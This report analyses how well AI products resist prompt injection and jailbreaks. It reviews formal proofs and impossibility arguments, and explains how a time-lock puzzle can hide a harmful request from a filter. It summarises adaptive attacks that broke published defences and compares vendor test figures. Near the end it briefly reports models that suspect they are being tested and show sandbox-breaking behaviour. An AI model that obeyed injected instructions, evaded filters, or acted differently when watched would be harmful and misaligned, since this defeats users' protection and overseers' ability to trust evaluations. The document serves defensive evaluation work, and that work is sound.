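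The property that such designs aim for is called noninterference: untrusted data has no effect on trusted behaviour. Let $t$ be the trusted input, $u$ and $u'$ any two untrusted inputs, and $A$ the behaviour under protection, such as which tools the agent uses. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the definition compares probabilities. In simplified form, it requires

$$\Pr[A(t,u)=a]=\Pr[A(t,u')=a]$$

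for every possible behaviour $a$. Replacing a friendly email with a hostile one would then leave the agent exactly as likely to use each tool as before.

*The LLMbda Calculus* includes a computer-checked proof of a property of this kind. One version holds even when the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The proof applies to the program that actually calls the model, which removes a common gap between a design on paper and the software that implements it. However, the proof does not cover differences in whether a run finishes, so a hostile email might still make the agent hang.

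The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If the software marks a stranger's calendar entry as trusted, the proof still holds but gives no protection against that entry. *The LLMbda Calculus* warns that label tracking is easy to get wrong where data enters and leaves the system, and that deliberate exceptions are hard to audit. Exceptions are hard to avoid because, for example, paying an emailed bill requires passing the account number from the email to the payment tool. Once the vendor permits that, the proof no longer shows that the money goes to the right account.

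The guarantee does not cover all harms. The reading model can still produce a misleading summary, and a web page can still supply a false fact. Designs that treat the user as trusted do nothing to stop jailbreaks.

Strict separation makes some useful tasks impossible or requires the user to approve them. For example, the planner cannot write a program for "Do what Tom's email asks" without knowing what Tom wrote. *SPA* tests its design in AgentDojo, a controlled benchmark for attacks on AI agents, which it extends to cover sequences of requests. It reports a trade-off between security and usefulness when enforcement is strong. Benchmarks like this are still necessary when a proof exists, because they measure how much work the agent completes and can expose mistakes in the labels.

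### Arguments that complete protection is impossible

Security engineers have long dealt with attacks in which software treats data as instructions. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name. Programmers can prevent this by making the database handle commands and data separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers prompt injection different because a language model does not enforce that separation. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) reports the centre's warning that organisations may never fully prevent these attacks, and its advice to concentrate on limiting the damage.

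Schneier goes further, holding that prevention is impossible in the general case. A reader of his blog, Schneier on Security, objected that the paper he had linked in support was about jailbreaks and did not prove this. The reader accepted that models that take in everything as a single stream may always be open to confusion, but thought other architectures were possible. An earlier essay on the blog, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, is also less certain. It says general safeguards are impossible with today's models, but that nobody knows whether a model with a single channel for commands and data could be immune.

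*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that robustness cannot be guaranteed in a model that represents instructions and data in the same way, with nothing in the architecture to keep them apart. It argues that such a model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from, that untrusted text enters the computation that decides what to do, and that finite training cannot certify the model against the infinite number of ways to express one instruction. The last step shows only that a guarantee is missing, since a model may resist an attack even when nobody can prove that it will. The paper recommends separating instructions from data in the architecture, so its conclusion does not rule out guarantees for models designed that way.

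*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers a wrapper $D$ that rewrites each prompt before it reaches the model. It assumes that $D$ leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, meaning that small changes in the prompt produce small changes in the rewritten version. It also assumes that the space of prompts is connected, so that safe prompts shade into unsafe ones without a gap. If a prompt $z$ lies exactly on the border of the safe region, some sequence of safe prompts $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ approaches it. Since $D(x_i)=x_i$, the rewritten prompts also approach $z$. By continuity they approach $D(z)$ too, so $D(z)=z$, and the wrapper passes the borderline prompt through unchanged.

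A borderline prompt may do little harm. To show that a whole region of prompts remains unsafe despite the wrapper, the paper also has to assume that harm rises faster near the border than the wrapper can reduce it. Real prompts are also separate strings of characters, not points in a continuous space. The paper argues that any finite set of observations fits a continuous function, but the border points of that function need not correspond to anything a person could type. Most importantly for buyers, the theorem does not apply to systems that can reject a prompt, as many filters do.

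*Facts that the agent cannot check.* *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) makes an informal argument that applies to a wider range of products. An attacker can supply a false statement that, if true, would make the harmful action appropriate. For example, an email might tell a shop's assistant that the manager has approved a refund. If the assistant cannot check this, it will sometimes pay a fraudster if it accepts such emails and sometimes refuse a genuine refund if it rejects them. A human clerk would face the same problem. The paper acknowledges that an agent may be able to tell true statements from false ones, depending on what it can verify. In this example, the assistant could look for a signed approval in the shop's own records.

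### The limits of filtering

Many safeguards are filters that are smaller than the model they protect and use less computing power. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) showed in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that this difference in computing power can defeat a filter. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model, cannot see the model's internal workings, and must let ordinary prompts through. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers would accept.

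A time-lock puzzle hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. In the best-known version, the person setting the puzzle multiplies two large primes, $p$ and $q$, to get $n$. To open it, a solver must calculate

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

by starting with $r$ and squaring $t$ times. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has no shortcut, and extra processors do not help. The setter knows the primes and can replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. With toy values $p=7$, $q=11$, $t=10$ and $r=2$, that remainder is 4. The setter needs only $2^4=16$, which takes two squarings, while the solver needs ten to reach the same answer.

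In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The puzzle looks like random numbers, so the attacker can use it in place of the random numbers normally used to generate an innocent-looking prompt. The filter cannot distinguish the result from an innocent prompt. The model recovers the puzzle from the prompt, solves it and carries out the request.

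The theorem proves that this works on at least one model, not on every model. In an earlier version of the research, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball and colleagues acknowledged that their model may behave in a "contrived" way. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore broader than the theorem. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter should work whatever is inside the model, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good answer to a vendor that promises its guardrail will secure any model, but it does not show that a filter fails on a particular model.

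Ball and colleagues also ran small experiments with two existing filters. Many known jailbreaks got through, and the number generally rose when the requests took more computation to understand. These results make the theorem's central premise more plausible for real products, but the experiments measured weaknesses in those two filters and did not reproduce the full construction in the proof.

A second theorem covers filters on what the model writes, including filters that run for longer than the model. It applies when harm is extremely hard to recognise from the text, as it might be in a complex business plan that causes damage years later. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem does not rule out a filter that reliably catches, say, card numbers. They conclude that outside auditors need access to a model's internal workings, because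 testing only inputs and outputs cannot guarantee safety.

None of these arguments can be used to predict how often attacks will succeed against a particular product. The attack success rate within fifteen attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. Rates can fall like this even if the problem is never fully solved, which OpenAI has admitted is possible, according to The Decoder. An impossibility proof gives buyers a reason to doubt the claim that a product "cannot be tricked", but they can't use it to judge whether a 2% risk is acceptable or whether next year's model will do better.

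### Claims that a stranger could check

| Marketed claim | What a proof or design can show |
|---|---|
| "No change smaller than this can alter the label on this picture" | A stranger who can run the classifier can repeat the certification, with a small, known chance of error |
| "Text in an email cannot choose which tools our assistant uses" | A stranger can check this from the proof, the program and its labelling rules, including every exception |
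| "Our assistant always summarises hostile emails accurately" | Separating the planner from the text does not establish this, because the reading model can still make false statements |
| "Our fast filter makes any model safe" | The theorem on filtering contradicts this if the filter cannot see inside the model and time-lock puzzles exist |
| "Attacks succeed less than 1% of the time" | Testing has to establish this, unless a design rules out the attacks altogether |

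To verify the email claim, an outsider also needs to know that the product runs the program in the proof. Customers who install the program on their own computers can compare it with the published version. If the vendor runs the service, customers see only its behaviour and have to rely on the vendor, or an auditor with access to the servers, to confirm which program is running.

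## Laboratory experiments with attackers who adapt

When no proof covers a product, the vendor has to test it, and the easiest test is to run a fixed list of known attacks. A product can pass because it resists manipulation in general or because it recognises the attacks on the list. Real attackers can watch what the product blocks and try something else. Researchers have measured how much this adaptation matters by attacking published defences with methods tailored to each one.

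### Why a fixed list can mislead

Suppose a company trains a filter on a thousand published attacks and tests it on two hundred more from the same collection. The filter may catch them all because it has learned phrases common in that collection. This would be a fair test for most uses of machine learning, since future inputs will resemble past ones, but attackers look for inputs that are different.

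Lists of attacks also go out of date. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the standard attack from the AgentDojo benchmark against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, with no defence added, and it never worked. An automated attacker that could revise its attempts succeeded in 75% of the same test cases. A vendor could therefore have added a useless defence to GPT-5 Mini and reported a 0% success rate for the standard attack.

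Some tests fall between a fixed list of attacks and an adaptive attacker. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one such test on Google's Gemini 2.0, in which the researchers optimised attacks against the model without a defence and then tried them on the model with one. These transfer attacks suit the model better than an old list would, but the attacker does not adjust them in response to the defence.

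### The record with image classifiers

Researchers first learned this lesson with image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting pictures that an attacker had altered. They considered three kinds of attacker: one who does not know the detector exists, one who knows exactly how it works, and one who knows its type but must develop the attack on a copy they built themselves. Six of the ten methods were much weaker than their designers believed, even against the attacker who knew nothing about them. Attacks designed for each detector defeated all ten, although a few methods forced the attacker to alter the pictures slightly more.

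One of those detectors caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same attack method at the protected system, and it succeeded every time, with changes to the pictures that were only about 10% larger on average.

A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's designers claimed it could withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Such an attacker normally uses the gradient, a calculation that shows how to change each pixel to push the classifier towards a mistake. Seven of the defences made the gradient missing, random or unusable, so the usual attacks failed and the defences looked strong, but pictures that could fool the classifier still existed. Athalye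 and colleagues estimated a useful gradient in other ways, and defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly, within the limits each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

They also listed signs that a test has failed to challenge a defence. For example, an attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% means that the attack is faulty. Readers of a vendor's report can similarly look for the attack's success rate on the unprotected product. If the attack fails there too, as the standard one did on GPT-5 Mini, the test doesn't show whether the defence works.

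The evidence supported the designers' claims for one of the nine defences. Madry and colleagues had trained a classifier on attacks that they recomputed throughout training to target its current state. Athalye and colleagues attacked it and found nothing to invalidate the original results. But the classifier labelled only 47% of pictures correctly when each pixel could be changed by up to 8 levels out of 256. An ordinary classifier labels 95% of unaltered pictures from the same collection correctly.

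Nasr and colleagues cite later studies, including a 2020 paper by Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry, as evidence that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break image defences published at top conferences.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) applies the same approach to twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In their designers' own tests, attacks on most of these defences almost never succeeded. Nine of the paper's fourteen authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and it is in the programme of USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference.

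Three of the twelve defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text and tells the model not to obey instructions in it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. RPO adds a safety instruction automatically optimised against known jailbreaks. Another three, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters.

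The last two defenses depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes one of the same actions, MELON attributes that action to the untrusted text.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, all of which repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores how close each came to success, and uses the most promising to write the next batch.

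- The gradient method uses the model's inner workings to choose changes. Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable for text and used it only against RPO.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model receives a reward for each partial success and gradually improves. It had 32 sessions of five tries for each test case.
- The random search works like selective breeding, with a language model producing variations on the best earlier attempts. It could make up to 800 attempts per test case, but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.
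- More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the random search succeeded 96% of the time.

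Nasr and colleagues also used the random search to attack the other seven defences on 80 AgentDojo test cases. The table gives the results for two of the models they protected with these defences. The last column is the share of legitimate tasks that the Gemini agent completed.

| Defence | Standard attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Random search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Random search, GPT-5 Mini | Legitimate tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
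|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The Protect AI rates exclude some test cases that the filter made impossible for the attacker, so they are not strictly comparable with the other rates.

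With Gemini, the standard attack had a 0% success rate against both PIGuard and MELON, but both failed against most of the adaptive attacks. PIGuard resisted these attacks best, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed by almost half.

Nasr and colleagues summarise their results as attack success above 90% for most defences. This is true of the best attack on each defence, but attack success stayed below 90% for every defence on GPT-5 Mini. They also write that the prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. This fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting appears to have lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of that difference could be luck, because the search results vary considerably between runs. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also produce a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini, but they did not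 test this.

The human attackers did better than the search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual succeeded in 75%. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

Most of their individual attempts failed, and some defences made success much rarer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% with it. For a company that receives a few clumsy attacks a year, that reduction could matter more than somebody eventually getting through. But these comparisons are rough. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, presumably because the two challenges attracted different people or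 different amounts of effort.

### What adaptation adds

An adaptive attacker usually also makes more attempts and uses more computing power, so a high success rate doesn't by itself show that adaptation was responsible. Two other studies help separate these effects.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The defences included filters, warnings in the prompt, rewording of untrusted text and extra training. Without any defence, ordinary attacks succeeded in 56% of 100 test cases on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. Most defences lowered these rates, one of them to 12% on Vicuna. When Zhan and colleagues tailored an attack to each defence, the success rate rose above 50% in every case, on both models.

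The researchers then compared attacks tailored to each defence with attacks optimised against the undefended model. Against a filter that flags garbled text, tailoring the attack raised the success rate from 24% to 76% on Vicuna and from 22% to 61% on Llama. Against the defence that rewords untrusted text, the rate on Llama rose from 8% to 54%. Both kinds of attack required heavy computation, so most of the increase probably came from targeting the defence.

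*Adaptive Adversaries* tested larger commercial models, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each playing both attacker and defender. Each attacker had up to 15 attempts at a scenario and could see how its earlier attempts had gone, while the defender started afresh each time. Across 945 such contests, the success rate on the first attempt was 0% against Claude and GPT and 1.0% against Gemini. Within 15 attempts it was 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising. The paper's abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, has slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

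Extra attempts would have raised the rates even if the attackers had learned nothing. Only three of the 945 first attempts worked, or 0.32%. At that rate, the formula for independent attempts gives

$$1-(1-0.0032)^{15} \approx 4.7\%,$$

and the actual rate across all three defenders was 11.4%. The published rates for ready-made attacks fell below this formula, so a result above it suggests that the later attempts were better than the first ones. Three successes are too few for a reliable estimate, but the researchers also tested the point directly in three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that information had the same 15 attempts and won none of 36.

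The study also shows that attacks collected on one product can be a poor test of another. When the researchers replayed 62 successful sequences of attempts unchanged, the sequences worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 12% against the other two. A vendor that tested its model only with attacks that had beaten a competitor's model would have seen a success rate closer to 12%.

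The defenders also had different weaknesses. In a larger follow-up, Claude revealed a protected password in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. But Gemini accepted a forged claim of authority in 26 of 60 contests, and Claude never did. An attacker who learns from failures can shift to whatever a particular model handles badly, and an average over all scenarios doesn't show how well that would work. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn tests of commercial models and found that rankings can also depend on the number of turns.

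These results may understate what a skilled person could do, because AI attackers sometimes refuse to write an attack. The defenders also had no real tools and produced only text. The researchers counted an attack as successful if that text contained a forbidden decision, action or secret.

### Defences designed to leave the attacker no choice

Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the test cases. A low attack success rate on such cases is therefore poor evidence of how these designs cope with harder ones. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing them on tasks where the agent has to read untrusted text before it can decide what to do.

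Five of the paper's authors had also helped design CaMeL, so an adaptive test of it by people with no stake in the design would be more persuasive. The paper shows little sign of favoritism elsewhere. Six of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, yet it reports a 90% attack success rate against Google's Model Armor.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of systems, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, in which fixed rules outside the model control what the agent may do. Several of the designers report that their systems stopped almost all attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark. AgentDojo comes only with standard attacks, so unless the designers added their own, these results don't show what happens when an attacker studies the rules and looks for mislabelled data and overly broad exceptions.

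### Laboratory attackers and commercial products

A vendor could object that these attackers had advantages no criminal would have. This is largely true of Zhan and colleagues, who had full access to the models and the defences. A company that keeps its model private does not give customers that access. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacker each filter's confidence score, which a real product might hide, but the contestants had no such help and still succeeded. Information about the defence helped but was not essential. On Llama-3.3, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without any description of how MELON worked, and in 95% when it had the paper and the code.

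Computing power seems to have given the attacker less of an advantage than the budget of 800 attempts suggests. Successful searches against a defended Gemini 2.5 Pro typically needed 14 to 46 attempts, depending on the defence. A product that suspends a user after five suspicious messages might stop that attacker, but it would be less effective against someone who can open new accounts or practise on a separate copy.

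Nasr and colleagues ignored the resources an attack requires, as cryptographers often do, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Buyers usually want to know about those resources too, since few criminals will spend a week on an attack that earns them fifty dollars. The 90% figures therefore do not reliably predict how often customers will suffer successful attacks.

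Most of the twelve defences were research prototypes, so the results may not apply to commercial products, which combine several layers. The experiments did include Model Armor, a commercial product, and some combinations of defences. Adding PIGuard to the specially trained MetaSecAlign model lowered the search's success rate from 96% to 64%, but also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 73% to 38%. None of the experiments included account suspensions, human approval of risky actions or staff watching for suspicious activity.

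The software around a model can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. In the *Adaptive Adversaries* competition, which used a single fixed model, attack success rates varied by 26.5 percentage points across entrants' defensive software. A vendor may therefore be right that its complete product is much stronger than the parts that researchers have broken. To show this, it would have to let an adaptive attacker try the complete product.

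The twelve defences were also not a random sample, and Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. The failure of all twelve therefore doesn't establish how likely the next product is to fail. It does show that weak defences can easily pass fixed tests, which limits what a buyer can conclude from a pass.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a product would withstand an adaptive attacker. If every strong product passes the fixed test and 90% of weak ones do too, a pass raises that chance only to

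$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times 0.9}\approx 22\%.$$

If only 10% of weak products could pass an adaptive test, passing that test would raise the chance to 71%. The percentages are invented, but the experiments suggest that the first case is close to the truth for many published defences. The benefit of an adaptive test also depends on the attacker's skill, because an unskilled attacker lets weak products pass even if the vendor calls the test adaptive.

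A fixed test can still support a narrower claim. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and a vendor whose product blocks every attack in a published list can truthfully say so. An outsider with the list and access to the product can easily check that claim. Checking resistance to adaptive attackers takes more skill, many more attempts, and permission to make them. Nasr and colleagues ask researchers who propose a defence to publish its code and give people an easy way to attack it.

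## What vendors report about their own products

Vendors can attack their own products before release, with the safeguards on or off, and make as many attempts as they like. No outsider has as much access, so vendors' system cards contain some of the most detailed evidence about commercial products. But vendors also choose the tests, decide which results to publish, and write the summary that most customers read.

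### Anthropic's browser and coding tests

In May 2026, Anthropic published a browser test of its new model, Claude Opus 4.8. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, searched for web content that would hijack a Claude model while it worked for a user. Anthropic then selected 129 web environments that it had kept out of the models' training and made ten attempts in each. A program checked whether each attack had worked. When the model used extended reasoning, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them.

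The coding test used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. The standard version found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models, so the two companies trained a stronger version against older Claude models. This version succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on Opus 4.8 without safeguards and 2.09% with them. In a third test, Shade attacked the model while it operated a computer through the screen. The table gives the results of all three tests with extended reasoning on.

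| Test of Opus 4.8 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser (129 scenarios) | 10 | 31.5%, 0.5% | 62.8%, 3.9% |
| Coding (40 scenarios) | 200 | 7.03%, 2.09% | 57.5%, 37.5% |
| Computer use (14 scenarios) | 200 | 7.14%, 5.11% | 50.0%, 57.1% |

Without safeguards, attempts succeeded much more often in the browser than in coding, but with safeguards they succeeded more often in coding. A customer who saw only one of these comparisons could misjudge which use is riskier.

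The safeguards include probes, which are small detectors trained on the model's internal activity. In the computer-use test, the safeguards made little difference, and the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight with them. In one scenario, all 200 attempts failed without safeguards, but one succeeded with them. Anthropic says the change is not statistically significant.

Without safeguards, turning off extended reasoning lowered the browser rate from 31.5% to 17.8% but raised the coding rate from 7.03% to 17.44%.

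The red-teamers developed the browser attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran the same attacks on other models. Anthropic acknowledges that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. VentureBeat therefore overstated the difficulty of the test when it described an attacker that adapted in real time.

Reusing the attacks may also have biased the comparison between Opus 4.8 and its predecessor in Opus 4.8's favor. The attacks worked in 40.0% of attempts on Opus 4.7, the model the red-teamers had targeted, and in 31.5% on Opus 4.8. In the coding test, where Shade had trained on models older than both, Opus 4.7 did better, with an attack success rate of 2.34% compared with 7.03% for Opus 4.8.

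Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a success rate for browser attacks of 3.7% without safeguards and no successes with them. The May figures were for the protections Anthropic had already deployed, while the July figures were for auto mode, its strongest set, which also checks the agent's actions. When Anthropic retested Opus 4.8 in auto mode, one attempt in 1,290 (0.08%) succeeded, so most of the fall from 0.5% to zero came from the stronger safeguards, not from the new model.

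The fall from 31.5% to 3.7% is better evidence that the model itself improved. However, the rates for Opus 4.8 without safeguards are identical in the two cards, so Anthropic probably reused the attacks that red-teamers had found on Opus 4.7. Attacks developed against Opus 5 might succeed more often. The old attacks still worked in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5, a newer model, without safeguards.

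### Why the figures cannot be ranked

VentureBeat compared the prompt injection results that four vendors had published by the spring of 2026.

| Product | Where the attacks appeared | Source of the attacks | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Web pages, in the browser test | Red-teamers working on an earlier Claude model | 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
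| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Connectors | Attacks that OpenAI already knew | Robustness score of 0.963 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | None published | None published | Greater resistance, with no figure |
| LlamaFirewall (Meta) | Tasks for an AI agent | The AgentDojo benchmark | Attack success cut from 17.6% to 1.75% |

Connectors link an assistant to outside services such as email or shared files. OpenAI's connector score measures resistance to attacks, so higher is better. It fell from 0.998 for an earlier model, GPT-5.4-thinking, to 0.963. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or about eighteenfold. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI did not present the change as a regression.

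That 3.7% matches the browser rate for Opus 5 without safeguards only by coincidence. OpenAI used known attacks on connectors, while Anthropic used attacks that professionals had developed for web pages. A model might do well on one test and badly on the other. GPT-5.5 would look far safer to a buyer who compared its 0.963 with the 31.5% for Opus 4.8, but nobody had tried the same attacks on both models.

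Google's claim about Gemini 3 is even harder for a buyer to assess, because Google has not published a figure showing how large the claimed improvement was. VentureBeat found that the company's separate safety report described red-team attacks in several fields, but not prompt injection. Google has published detailed research on injection attacks against the earlier Gemini 2.0, so the missing figure does not mean that the company runs no such tests.

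Meta's figures are for LlamaFirewall, a guardrail product rather than a model. It combines a classifier called PromptGuard 2 with AlignmentCheck, which audits the agent. Meta reports that together they reduced the success of standard attacks by a factor of ten on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Nasr and colleagues found that PromptGuard alone gave Gemini 2.5 Pro little protection against adaptive attacks, but they did not test the full LlamaFirewall, which might do better.

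A single vendor's models can also rank differently from one test to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results that OpenAI added to its GPT-5.6 card in August 2026. Indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on Sol, the most capable version, compared with 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. The order was reversed on the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card for Opus 5, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time on Sol, 30.4% on Terra and 43.9% on Luna.

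Anthropic's models also do well on some tests and poorly on others. In its summary of the Mythos 5 tests, Anthropic reported the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. But Mythos 5 failed in 29.7% of browser attempts without safeguards, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5. The earlier Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, according to VentureBeat, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, the success rate in that test was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

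### How far reporting has converged

OpenAI disclosed much more about its next flagship. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops the connectors test because recent models scored too high for it to distinguish between them. It replaces the single score with separate results for direct and indirect injections, and adds a test by Gray Swan. Anthropic had retired an older Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason. Replacing a test that has become too easy is sensible, but the new results can't be compared with the old ones, so readers can no longer tell whether the fall in OpenAI's connectors score was a lasting problem.

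Anthropic and OpenAI now both report the chance of a successful attack within 1, 10 and 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark for indirect injection, which is progress towards a common measure. The rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 2.0% for Opus 5, but the companies did not use the same set of attacks. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from early 2026, and OpenAI used 1,810, including some from a later round.

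GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both sets of results, and its rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The larger set may contain harder attacks, or the two companies may have tested different versions or settings of Sol. If the same ratio applied to Astra, its rate on Anthropic's set would be about 6%, still higher than Opus 5's. But the ratio may not apply, because attacks that are harder for one model are not always harder for another. Astra also had safeguards switched on, while the Claude models did not.

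OpenAI's internal results look better than Gray Swan's. On OpenAI's own test of indirect injections, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol, so the attack success rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell only about threefold. The two rates have different units, so the comparison is rough.

Training may explain part of the difference. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train its models against injections and to test them. A model trained this way may learn patterns specific to GPT-Red's attacks as well as general resistance. OpenAI tried to rule this out in its jailbreak tests by including attackers it had not used in training, but it describes no such precaution for its internal injection test. The Gray Swan result is therefore the better guide to how Astra would fare against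 an unfamiliar attacker.

### Launch claims and the tests behind them

Most customers see a launch announcement before the system card, if they read the card at all. A short claim has to omit details, some of which would change what a reader concludes.

OpenAI said Astra was "significantly more robust than its predecessors", by which it meant more resistant to jailbreaks. One of the tests behind this claim used a fixed set of prompts from automated attackers that OpenAI had told to defeat its past models. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that older models did badly because the prompts were designed to beat them. The test therefore exaggerates Astra's lead.

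A second test supports the claim better. Its attackers could read each reply and adapt, and OpenAI had kept them out of training. Astra received credit only if it gave no harmful help in any attempt, and it still did better than earlier models.

The announcement also doesn't mention that OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect it in use. The results may therefore understate the robustness of the finished product.

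**"Stronger prompt injection robustness in browser use than previous models."** Anthropic wrote this about Opus 4.5 when it launched a new version of its browser extension. The test used an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic gives results for the model alone, with the old safeguards and with improved ones:

| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
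|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The claim is accurate for the models alone, but in the improved product they differ by only half a percentage point. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, since each figure comes from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. Users of the extension gained far more from the improved safeguards than from the change of model. The sentence about the model omits this, but Anthropic published the figures and described the new safeguards in the same announcement.

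Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) presented two versions of one model. The company said that strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allowed it to offer Fable to everyone. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before.

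Both statements could be true if the earlier classifiers had blocked many harmless requests. But the number of blocks would also fall if the new classifiers missed more harmful ones. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would have to run the same jailbreaks against both versions and count the successes, then send both the same legitimate requests and count the blocks. The 55% figure measures how much less often the product interrupts its users, so it can't show how well the product stops attackers.

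Help Net Security also reports Anthropic's admission that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were in a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when a prompt looks like a test, attacks could succeed less often in the laboratory than in real use.

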